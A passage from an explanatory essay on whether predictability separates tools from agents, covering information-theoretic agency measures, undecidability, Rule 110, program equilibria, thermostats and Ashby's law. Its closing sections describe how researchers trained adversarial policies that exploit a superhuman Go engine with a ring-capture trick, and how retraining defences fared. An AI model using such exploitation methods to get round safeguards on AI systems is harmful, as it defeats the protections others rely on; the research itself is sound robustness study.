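P cannot exceed one half, because the shared information cannot exceed either H(S′) or H(S) + H(A), and the smaller of these is at most half their sum.

Their second measure compares uncertainty in the two directions of time:

ΔH = H(S′|S,A) − H(S,A|S′)

The first term is how uncertain the next state is when we know the present state and action. The second is how uncertain the state and action are when we know only what followed. According to Hafez and colleagues, a system has agency if it meets three conditions:

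- Choice: H(A|S) > 0, so the state does not completely fix the action.
- Effect: MI(A; S′|S) > 0, so the action helps to predict the next state even when we know the present one.
- Asymmetry: ΔH is not zero.

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, ran 600 simulations of a double pendulum with no action variable. P averaged about 0.48 and ΔH about 0. They then tested 21 frozen policies, trained with SAC or PPO, on a simulated running figure called HalfCheetah, where P was 0.33 and ΔH was −0.56. They call this drop in P a "structural signature of agency" and attribute it to actions that depend on observations. They also report a P of 0.275 for conversations between language models.

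The pendulum result is little evidence about chaos, because P measures predictability only one step ahead and the simulations recorded the pendulum's state a thousand times a second. With the exponent of 2 per second in the invented example above, an error grows by only 0.2 per cent in a thousandth of a second, so even a strongly chaotic pendulum would seem almost perfectly predictable. The chaos measurements are also doubtful. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* reports average exponents of −6.6 and −8.6, but *Dynamics and non-integrability of the variable-length double pendulum* (2026) notes that exponents in a frictionless system come in pairs of opposite sign, so the largest cannot be negative. Either the reported numbers measure something else or the calculation was wrong.

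### Where zero and one third come from

A short derivation explains the values of ΔH. A conditional entropy is the joint entropy minus the entropy of what we already know, so

H(S′|S,A) = H(S,A,S′) − H(S,A)

H(S,A|S′) = H(S,A,S′) − H(S′)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the joint entropy and leaves

ΔH = H(S′) − H(S,A)

Now suppose the system is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not drift over time. The next state then has the same entropy as the present one, so H(S′) = H(S). With no action variable, ΔH = H(S) − H(S) = 0. With one, H(S,A) = H(S) + H(A|S), and therefore

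ΔH = −H(A|S)

So the pendulum's ΔH had to be about zero because it had no action variable. A passive system with a lot of randomness would give the same result. In a stationary system, the asymmetry condition is the choice condition with a minus sign, so it adds no evidence of agency. If HalfCheetah's gait was roughly steady, its ΔH of −0.56 means that about 0.56 bits of uncertainty remained about the action given the recorded state. The two papers interpret the minus sign in opposite ways. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* says it means that backward prediction is more uncertain, which fits the formula, while *The Informational Cost of Agency* says it means that forward prediction is more uncertain.

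The value of one third also has a simple explanation. If the state and action together fix the next state, the mutual information equals H(S′). In a stationary system this gives

P = H(S) / [2H(S) + H(A)]

Without an action variable, P is one half. If the action has half as much entropy as the state, P is 0.4, and if all three entropies are equal, P is one third. The formula does not test whether the actions respond to the state. Random actions would lower P in the same way, because any varying action adds to the total uncertainty in the denominator.

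The estimation method can also produce a P of about one third. Hafez and colleagues sorted each HalfCheetah measurement into one of three bins, combined the bins by body part, and estimated the entropies from windows of 300 steps. If almost every step in a window shows a new combination, all three estimated entropies approach log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. The next state also appears completely determined, because no combination recurs with a different result. P is then close to one third, even for pure noise. The published figures do not rule this out, and *The Informational Cost of Agency* leaves a systematic check of the bins and window lengths to future work.

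The measures may still be useful for detecting faults. In 168 trials with disturbances such as stronger gravity or noisy sensors, an alarm based on P, ΔH and the two terms of ΔH detected the disturbance 89 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for an alarm based on reward. Part of that advantage came from having four chances to raise the alarm, since each measure alone detected between 69 and 73 per cent. There was no separate test of the false-alarm rate. A change in a machine's usual statistics can reveal a fault whether or not the machine is an agent.

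### A dial, a pendulum's arm and a deterministic walker

A passive machine driven by random inputs can pass all three conditions. One example is a dial with eight positions. At each step someone rolls an eight-sided die and turns the dial forward by that number. There is choice because the position S does not determine the roll A, and there is effect because the roll changes the next position. Each of the three entropies is 3 bits, so ΔH is 3 − 6 = −3 and P is 3/9, or one third.

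The roll is something done to the dial, not an action of the dial, but nothing in the formulas distinguishes the two. Whoever applies them has to decide beforehand which variable is the action, and therefore where the agent is.

The double pendulum itself can pass the test for agency if we label its parts differently, even though its motion stays the same. Let S be the angle and speed of the lower rod, and let A be the angle and speed of the upper one. S does not determine A, so there is choice. The upper rod pulls on the lower one, so there is effect. If the motion is stationary, ΔH is −H(A|S), which is now negative.

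A deterministic policy has the opposite problem. If we observe everything the policy uses, the state fixes the action, so H(A|S) is zero. There is then no choice and, in a stationary system, no asymmetry. There is also no effect, because once we know the state, we learn nothing new from the action. Young and Pugeault's walkers had policies of this kind. A walker would fall over if its motors stopped, but by these conditions the walkers would have no agency and their actions would have no effect.

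Adding slight random jitter to the motors would give the walker choice and effect. Hiding part of the state from the observer could do the same without changing the walker. Sorting measurements into three bins hides much of the state, since two positions in the same bin can lead to different actions. HalfCheetah's 0.56 bits could therefore come from randomness in the policies, the coarse bins, or both.

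## Programs with open source code: what reading the rules reveals

A chaotic pendulum is hard to forecast because nobody can measure its starting position exactly. A computer program that takes whole numbers or text avoids this problem, since anyone can copy its input without error. If we also have the source code, the text of the program's instructions, we know both the rules and the input exactly, but the program may still surprise us.

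### Turing's surprises

In an essay on whether machines can think, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) considered the objection that a machine can never "take us by surprise". This is a variant of Ada Lovelace's remark that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what "we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he had not calculated carefully enough what to expect. He attributed the objection to the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. Someone who has learned the rules of chess, for example, may not know who will win from a given position.

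Later in the essay, Turing described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for an untried number. He was answering people who argued that humans cannot be machines because no complete set of rules governs their behaviour. The program followed fixed rules, but he doubted that an observer could find them even in a thousand years. Trying all 10^16 numbers at two seconds each would take over 600 million years.

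Turing challenged people who saw only the program's replies, whereas the predictability test concerns someone who knows the rules and could run the program on a second computer. So the program does not refute claim 1, that knowing a tool's rules makes its output predictable. But it does show that an observer who cannot look inside even a very simple machine can fail to predict its output.

### The halting theorem

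Reading the code has limits too. The best-known limit is that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input or run forever. This result, the halting theorem, goes back to a 1936 proof by Turing.

The proof is short. Suppose someone has written such a checker, H. We can then use H to write a program called Contrary, which does the following:

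1. Ask H whether Contrary will stop.
2. If H answers "it will stop", loop forever.
3. If H answers "it will run forever", stop.

Programmers know how to give a program access to its own text, so the first step is allowed. Whatever H answers about Contrary is wrong, so no such checker can exist.

Although each checker has some program that defeats it, no single program defeats them all, so this result does not show that programs are unpredictable in general. If H is a real, imperfect checker that always gives some answer, we can easily predict Contrary by running H and expecting the opposite of its answer. Contrary is three lines long, pursues no goal and is unpredictable only to H.

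The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A deterministic machine with finite memory and no new inputs must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, we could therefore always find out whether it stops by running it until one of these happens. This could take far too long, because a machine with a million on-off parts has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with about 300,000 digits. But most programs that people use finish quickly, and we can replay any run that finishes.

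In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to other questions about programs. Rice's theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it depends on what a program does rather than how its text is written. No checker can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property.

For example, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program squares the number it receives. Given any program p and input i, we could write a new program that runs p on i and then squares the number it receives. The new program squares numbers exactly when p stops on i, so the checker could also be used to determine whether p stops on i, which no program can do for every p and i.

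Rice's theorem only rules out a single method of predicting properties that works for all programs. It doesn't affect the proof that cars and walkers never both get green at the pedestrian crossing, because that proof concerns one controller with four phases. Engineers can also write programs in restricted languages that are easier to check, or use checkers that sometimes return "don't know".

If agency depends only on how a program responds to its inputs, the theorem applies to agency too, and no program could sort all programs into agents and non-agents. Similarly, no program can tell, for every program, whether it squares numbers, even though squaring is a clear idea. So the lack of a general checker is not evidence that a program is an agent, or that the concept of agency is confused.

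### Rule 110

Even when a program is certain to finish, running it may be the quickest way we have to get its result. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. His main examples are cellular automata, in which a simple rule repeatedly updates all the cells in a row at once.

One of these is Rule 110, which Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, states in one sentence. A 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if the cells on both sides are 1. All other cells stay the same. Starting from a single 1, the first seven steps are:

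```
00000001
00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111
00110001
01110011
11010111
```

Rule 128 has a shortcut of a kind that nobody has found for Rule 110. Under Rule 128, a cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. After t steps, a cell is therefore 1 exactly when it and the t cells on each side of it were all 1 at the start. This lets us find a cell's value after a million steps from the starting row, without working out the rows in between.

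Wolfram points out in *A New Kind of Science* that computational irreducibility is a different obstacle to prediction from chaos. We can know an irreducible system's rules and exact starting state and still need almost as many steps to predict its behavior as the system takes to produce it.

It is less certain that Rule 110 is irreducible. Cook gave the first proof that it can emulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. But *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) points out that this proof settled only questions about an unlimited future, not how hard it is to predict a fixed number of steps. The proof therefore doesn't show that a shortcut for Rule 110 would be a shortcut for every program.

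Later work made the emulation much faster and so, according to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), showed that predicting Rule 110 is "P-complete". Roughly, this means that if many processors working in parallel could predict it dramatically faster, they could do the same for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but P-completeness does not rule out smaller speedups.

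In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) formally defined a system as irreducible if every way of computing a later state must also compute something close to each earlier state. They proved that no computation can predict such a system faster than simulating it. But *Explaining Emergence* (2023) reported that nobody had yet proved that Rule 110, or any other system, meets this definition.

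Even if Rule 110 is irreducible, it is not an agent, so a lack of shortcuts is not evidence of agency. People also often use tools for which they have no shortcut, which answers the objection that a row of cells is not a tool either. For example, an engineer simulates a bridge in a storm because there is no quicker way to find out whether it will hold. If claim 1 required shortcut prediction, it would exclude many of the most useful tools.

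### Predicting less detail

In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether automata that seem to have no shortcuts become predictable when we ignore some of the detail. They examined all 256 rules in which a cell's next value depends on itself and its two neighbours. (Three cells can form eight patterns, and each pattern can lead to 0 or 1, which gives 2^8 rules.)

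Their method groups the cells into blocks, keeps only some of the information about each block, and looks for a new rule that governs the blocks. The new rule has to meet this condition for every starting row a:

C(run A for T × t steps from a) = run B for t steps from C(a)

A is the original rule, B is the new one, C is the operation that discards detail, and T is the number of steps of A that correspond to one step of B. Running the full system for T steps and then discarding detail must give the same result as discarding detail first and then running the simpler system for one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a suitable B and C for 240 of the 256 rules.

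In one example, they started from Rule 146, whose patterns look random. They divided the row into blocks of three cells and recorded only whether all three were 1. Three steps of Rule 146 then correspond to one step of Rule 128, which has a shortcut. We can check this by hand, because under Rule 146 three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier. A block can be all 1s after 3,000 steps only if the 6,003 cells centred on it were all 1 at the start. We can therefore tell whether a block will be all 1s without running the automaton, even if we have no quick way to find the value of a single cell.

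The result for Rule 110 is much weaker. The pattern 01010 can occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so someone who tracks only that pattern can predict that every later row will lack it. Israeli and Goldenfeld acknowledged that this is trivial. They also took Rule 110's irreducibility as proved, but it has not been proved under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition. All their attempts failed for sixteen rules, and they did not know whether a larger search would have succeeded.

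Still, the method shows why we can sometimes predict a program's properties even without a shortcut. The proof about the crossing's green lights discards detail in a similar way.

### Programs that read each other

Claim 2, the other half of the predictability test, is that a system is a tool if knowing its rules makes its output predictable. Game theorists have studied programs that try to predict one another and benefit from being predictable.

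The programs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players cooperates or defects. Suppose each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does. In the ordinary game, two players who care only about their own points therefore both defect, although both would do better if they cooperated.

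*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other program's text. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

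This kind of cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that the program defects against a copy of itself that differs only in a comment, which the computer ignores.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a prediction. Their program FairBot reads its opponent's code and looks for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs because numbers can encode text.

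FairBot defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects, because it cannot find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof would have a false conclusion, and we assume that Peano arithmetic does not prove false statements about programs. For the same reason, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

FairBot's behaviour against itself is harder to work out. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen with a version of FairBot that stops searching once it has tried every proof up to a certain length. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95 per cent guessed that the search would fail and the program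 would defect. But if the length limit is high enough, both copies cooperate.

### How Löb's theorem produces cooperation

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb explains this. The statement □φ means "there is a proof of φ". Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ ("if there is a proof of φ, then φ is true"), it also proves φ.

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument that Barasz and colleagues give has four steps:

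1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first does, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A.
2. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can obtain a proof of A and a proof of B, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Combining these gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of "A and B".

Both programs therefore have the proof they need, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, then φ is true", and suppose we have already proved □φ → φ. If Ψ has a proof, we can combine that proof with the fact that it exists to get a proof of φ. Then φ is true, by our assumption. So if Ψ has a proof, φ is true, which is Ψ itself. We have therefore proved Ψ, which means Ψ has a proof, so φ is true.

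The same argument does not make FairBot defect, because FairBot responds only to proofs of cooperation. Critch and colleagues also studied a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this seemingly friendlier program defect against each other if their limit on proof length is high enough, because a proof that they will defect causes them to defect.

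Replay is usually hopeless for such programs if they search for proofs by trying every string of symbols. With 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters. But a short argument can still settle what the programs do, which gives us a shortcut.

However, finding the argument can be difficult. Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when their length-limited FairBot plays its mirror image, although each program is only about five lines long. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled the question four years later with a computer-checked proof. According to *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), it is still unknown how high the length limit must be for two copies of FairBot to cooperate.

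### The advantage of being predictable

FairBot gets 2 points against a copy of itself instead of 1 because the copy can determine what FairBot will do. The length-limited FairBot does not cooperate with an opponent whose code is too tangled for it to analyse, even if that opponent would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues therefore describe the program as rewarding "legible" cooperation. Similarly, in experiments where programs had only partial information about each other, Duclaux and colleagues found that more information made more cooperation sustainable.

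But being predictable isn't enough to earn cooperation. CooperateBot, which always cooperates, is as predictable as a program can be, and Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, to take advantage of it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against CooperateBot, which gets 0. To do well against PrudentBot, a program has to predictably cooperate with programs that cooperate and defect against those that defect.

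Programs can also secure cooperation by running each other's code. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent's code to see what the opponent would do against it, then does the same. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated copies cooperates immediately. Every copy above it then cooperates too. If the chance of cooperating immediately is 1 per cent, this takes 100 levels on average. The number of levels is random, but the result is always cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call programs of this type more robust than Tennenholtz's.

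### Newcomb's problem

Barasz and colleagues compare their game to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A person can take either just a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already guessed what the person will do and is almost certainly right. If it predicted that the person would take only the closed box, it put $1 million inside. Otherwise, it left the box empty.

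If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. This is the main argument for taking one box. The main argument for taking both is that the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, so taking the open box as well always adds $1,000. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39 per cent preferred both boxes and 31 per cent preferred one.

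Both camps offer the chooser reasons to act, which would be pointless if being predicted made the chooser a tool. Some philosophers hold that an infallible predictor would leave the person no real choice. Nozick avoided this problem by making the predictor almost certain to be right. Even so, a chooser whose actions can be forecast with 99 per cent accuracy is far more predictable than the paint stirrer with the chaotic paddle.

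### Are these programs really agents?

One could object that FairBot is an agent in name only. Barasz and colleagues put "agents" in quotation marks when they define their programs as formulas of arithmetic. For Tennenholtz, the players are the programmers, and the programs act on their behalf. FairBot could then be a tool, like a sealed bid with conditions attached, and its predictability would be no problem for claim 2.

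Levine replies to a broader version of the objection, that software cannot have goals because the goals belong to its users. He accepts this for calculators and compilers. But he argues that Dennett's intentional stance is increasingly useful for AI systems that carry out long tasks, since when such a system books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. FairBot makes one move and doesn't use the points at stake to choose it, so it seems much closer to a calculator.

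But neither of those reasons for denying that FairBot is an agent has to do with prediction. A system that did weigh the points, plan ahead and learn would have the same reason to let its opponent predict its move. The argument also extends to organisations of people. Critch and colleagues describe two institutions that open their internal rules to each other, each with a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will. They conjecture that such institutions could come to cooperate in much the same way as two FairBots.

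Someone could still defend claim 2 by saying that anything this predictable is no longer an agent. But that would make the claim true by definition, and it would mean that a company stops being an agent whenever it publishes a policy and follows it.

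## A thermostat and a Go engine: unpredictable actions, predictable results

A player facing FairBot needs to know its exact move. With most machines, people care more about the result, such as a warm room or a won game, and they can often predict it without knowing how the machine will get there. Control theory, the study of how devices hold a quantity steady, explains how people can predict the result when they can't predict the actions in advance, even for a very simple tool.

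### How a thermostat works

A thermostat's whole rule can fit in one line: turn the heater on when the room cools to 19.5°C, and off when it warms to 20.5°C. Berrisford (2019), in *Some commentary on Ashby’s cybernetics*, lists three parts that a regulator typically has: receptors that sense changes, a control centre that determines the response, and effectors that act. Here they are a thermometer, the switching rule and a heater, and they work as follows:

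1. Someone opens a door, and the room cools.
2. At 19.5°C, the thermostat turns the heater on.
3. The heater warms the room, which changes what the thermometer reads next.
4. At 20.5°C, the thermostat turns the heater off, and the room starts to cool again.

Like the pedestrian crossing, the thermostat works in a closed loop, which engineers call feedback. The feedback is negative, meaning that the response opposes the change that caused it. If an installer swapped the on and off commands, the feedback would be positive, and the heater would turn on in a slightly warm room and make it warmer still.

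Suppose the room loses 0.1°C an hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the air outside, and the heater adds 3°C an hour. The thermostat then produces roughly these cycles:

| Outside | Heater off for | Heater on for | Room temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 19.5 to 20.5°C |
| 0°C | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 19.5 to 20.5°C |
| −15°C | never | always | falls towards 15°C |

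To forecast the switching times, we need to know the weather precisely. If it is 9°C outside when we expected 10°C, each cycle takes about 86 minutes instead of 90. After half a day our forecast is off by half an hour, which is as long as the heater stays on each time. The error grows steadily, rather than exponentially as it does with a double pendulum, but we still can't forecast next week's switching times. We also don't know when people will open doors.

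The room temperature is much easier to forecast. It will be within half a degree of 20°C next Tuesday afternoon, as long as the air outside is between about −10°C and 20°C and nobody leaves a window open. If an open window tripled the heat loss on a freezing day, the room would fall towards 10°C even with the heater running constantly.

### Ashby's law

The thermostat keeps the temperature steady by varying what the heater does. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned this observation into a theorem, the law of requisite variety, which he published in 1956. *Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety* gives a version that counts possibilities: the number of possible results is at least the number of possible disturbances divided by the number of available responses. We can also state the law with entropy, the measure of uncertainty in bits:

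H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R)

D is the disturbance, R is the regulator's action and E is the result. The law assumes that, for any given action, different disturbances lead to different results. The proof then takes three steps:

1. Anyone who knows the action and the result can work out the disturbance. Once we know the action, the result is therefore at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R).
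2. Learning the action cannot, on average, make us less certain of the result, so H(E) ≥ H(E|R).
3. Learning the action can remove at most H(R) bits of uncertainty about the disturbance, so H(D|R) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

Imagine a dial with eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, that should point to 0. A gust of wind knocks it forward by anything from 0 to 7 positions, all equally likely, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. The regulator measures how far the dial has moved and can turn it back by 0, 2, 4 or 6 positions. These four actions can remove at most 2 bits, so at least 1 bit of uncertainty remains in the result. The regulator does best by turning the dial back by the largest even number that does not overshoot. The dial then ends at 0 or 1 with equal probability, which is exactly 1 bit. A regulator that could turn the dial back by any number from 0 to 7 could always return it to 0.

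Varied actions help only if they match the disturbances. The uncertainty that the action removes in step 3 is the mutual information between disturbance and action, so a stricter version of the law is

H(E) ≥ H(D) − MI(D; R)

If the regulator chose among its four actions at random, the actions would still have 2 bits of entropy, but the mutual information would be zero and the dial would be equally likely to end in any position. Similarly, a heater that someone turns on or off by tossing a coin is hard to predict but doesn't respond to the weather.

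Good regulation therefore requires actions that depend on the disturbances, so anyone who cannot foresee the disturbances cannot foresee the actions. Someone who knows the dial regulator's rule but not the strength of the next gust has a one in four chance of guessing its next action, but can predict far better where the dial will end up. A thermostat lacks the understanding that the UK Ministry of Defence required of an autonomous system, but it fits the part of the ministry's definition about prediction.

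*Ashby's Law of Requisite Variety* adds that "simple rules cannot govern complex systems", which goes further than the theorem. The theorem sets a minimum number of different actions for a regulator, but no minimum length for its rule. The rule for the dial's regulator fits in one sentence.

The law also has exceptions where its assumption fails. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, subtracts a further term for buffering, anything that passively absorbs disturbances. Thick walls, for example, keep a short gust from affecting a room. The entry also describes a bacterium that has only two actions, moving at random more often or less often, yet finds food and avoids poisons in quite a complex environment. It can do this because many places suit it, so different disturbances can lead to equally good results.

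A thermostat also has only two actions, but if it chooses between them once a minute, there are 2^60 possible sequences of on and off in an hour. The pedestrian crossing had the same number of possible histories in a minute.

### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, described the same pattern in human beings. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he asked what it means to believe that the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov is a better player than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. His best guess at either player's next move is whatever looks best to Yudkowsky himself, so he would make the same guess for both. His beliefs about them differ only in the result he expects, because he gives a higher probability to positions in which Kasparov has won.

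In his second example, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that the car will arrive, but not whether it will turn left or right at the next junction. He can predict this without knowing where the journey starts, but he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get there.

Yudkowsky contrasts the airport prediction with a shortcut for predicting the position of a coin that turns over once a minute. The shortcut works for any minute, whereas the reasoning about the airport predicts only the end of the journey.

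One reader objected that a pinball also follows an unpredictable path to a predictable end, the hole at the bottom, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to prove that the ball will reach the bottom, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not tell us who will win unless we also knew that he was trying to win. In fact, accurate odds for both players' moves in every position would be enough to calculate each player's chances. But a weak player cannot estimate those odds accurately, and knowing Kasparov's goal and strength makes up for that.

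A third reader, Richard, argued that none of Yudkowsky's examples was strange, because every control system behaves this way, including a room thermostat. The comparison holds under the second reader's criterion. Suppose we know only that the heater in the example above was on for a third of the time yesterday, when it was 10°C outside. If the outside temperature drops to 0°C and we assume that the heater will again be on for a third of the time, we will predict a room at 10°C. To predict the correct 20°C, we have to know what temperature the thermostat is set to maintain. Knowing its goal therefore helps us predict a thermostat, as it helps us predict Kasparov, and Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance towards thermostats too.

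### Vingean agency

We can be unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident that it will achieve its goal. This later became known as Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who discussed how hard it is to predict anyone smarter than oneself.

In *Vingean Agency*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski uses this pattern to define one kind of agency. In the definition, Bob believes Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He expects her actions to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of. He can't work out what she will do, so he can narrow down his expectations only by considering what would help or hurt her goals.

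Bob has little reason to track Alice's beliefs separately from his own, because he does not think she is wrong about anything. If she wants cheese and turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese on the left. But if Bob comes to understand more than Alice does, and can predict everything she will do, she no longer has Vingean agency for him. Demski gives the example of ants, which have little Vingean agency for him because he knows how they find the food in his house. They would have more for someone who didn't know.

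A person in another city who knows a thermostat's setting can predict the temperature but not when the heater will switch on, much as with Alice. That person lacks only a piece of information, since anyone who can read the thermometer and knows the rule can tell whether the heater will come on. Yudkowsky, by contrast, could know Kasparov's goal and see the entire chessboard but still not predict Kasparov's move, because he could not have found that move himself.

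This separates Kasparov from the thermostat, but not agents from tools. A driver who asks Google Maps for the fastest route knows the goal, trusts the result and could not have found the route alone. Giving the driver the same map and traffic data would hardly help. Demski's *Meaning & Agency* (2023) treats optimization as a type of Vingean agency, and a route planner optimizes, yet Google Maps was Karnofsky's standard example of a tool. Predictable results from unpredictable choices seem to indicate that a system is better than the observer at some task, whether or not it acts on the answer.

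Like predictability, Vingean agency depends on the observer. A reader of Demski's post did not see this as a problem, since any abstraction is unnecessary to someone who can calculate all the details. We could predict that a helium balloon will rise by tracking every molecule, but density would still be a good concept. This is a fair defence of Vingean agency as a concept, but it is less helpful for sorting machines into tools and agents, because a chess program would be an agent only to observers who play worse than it does.

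### An attack on a superhuman Go engine

Yudkowsky's forecasts depend on the system being good at reaching its goal in any situation it meets. Researchers have tested this assumption on KataGo, a program that plays Go. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board.

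The Go engine KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself, and its policy is frozen during play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 "visits", a measure of how much it searches before each move. Hardly anyone could predict its moves, but it seemed safe to predict that it would beat any human.

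Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random play and trained against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It first played early, weak versions, then stronger ones, and then the latest version with increasing amounts of search. When the adversary searched for a move, it used KataGo's network to estimate how KataGo would reply. It could submit any position to the network but could not inspect the network's internal numbers.

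The first adversary got KataGo to pass when passing would end the game with KataGo behind on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could not pass too early, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the corrected version, and it used a completely different method.

| KataGo's search per move | New adversary's wins |
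|---|---|
| None | 1,048 of 1,048 games (100%) |
| 4,096 visits | 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 games |

The last two rows are for KataGo without the correction for passing, but the correction made little difference. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

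The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

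Demski's Bob expects Alice to do at least as well as the best plan he can think of. In these positions, an amateur who notices that the ring is in danger can think of a better plan than KataGo's. KataGo is far stronger than the amateur in ordinary games, but it does not play better in every position an opponent can create.

Because KataGo's policy was frozen and anyone could run a copy, the adversary could estimate KataGo's replies closely enough to make the usual forecast of the result wrong. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search to get its exact replies, which is replay prediction, but this took so much computing that they used it only in limited tests.

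A thermostat has weaknesses of this kind too. If someone puts a hot lamp beside the thermometer, the heater stays off and the room gets cold. Anyone who reads the thermostat's rule can foresee this. KataGo's code and network were public, and many professionals had used it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they did. Most of those users treated KataGo as a tool for practice and analysis. So if claim 1 means that knowing a tool's rules lets us predict its results, KataGo is a counterexample.

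### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against that network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the attack.

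Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two other defences on later networks. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a neural network structured differently from KataGo's, to find out whether KataGo's structure had caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

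| Defence | New attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training from prepared positions (KataGo of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used variants of the ring. Humans find the variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to resist one often failed against the next. Tseng and colleagues also found a different weakness in the network of December 2023. It would give away two stones for no benefit, and then a rule against repeating positions would prevent it from recapturing. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

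The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker won 81 per cent of games against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds when it played at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little compute, but the next attacker could look for a different weakness.

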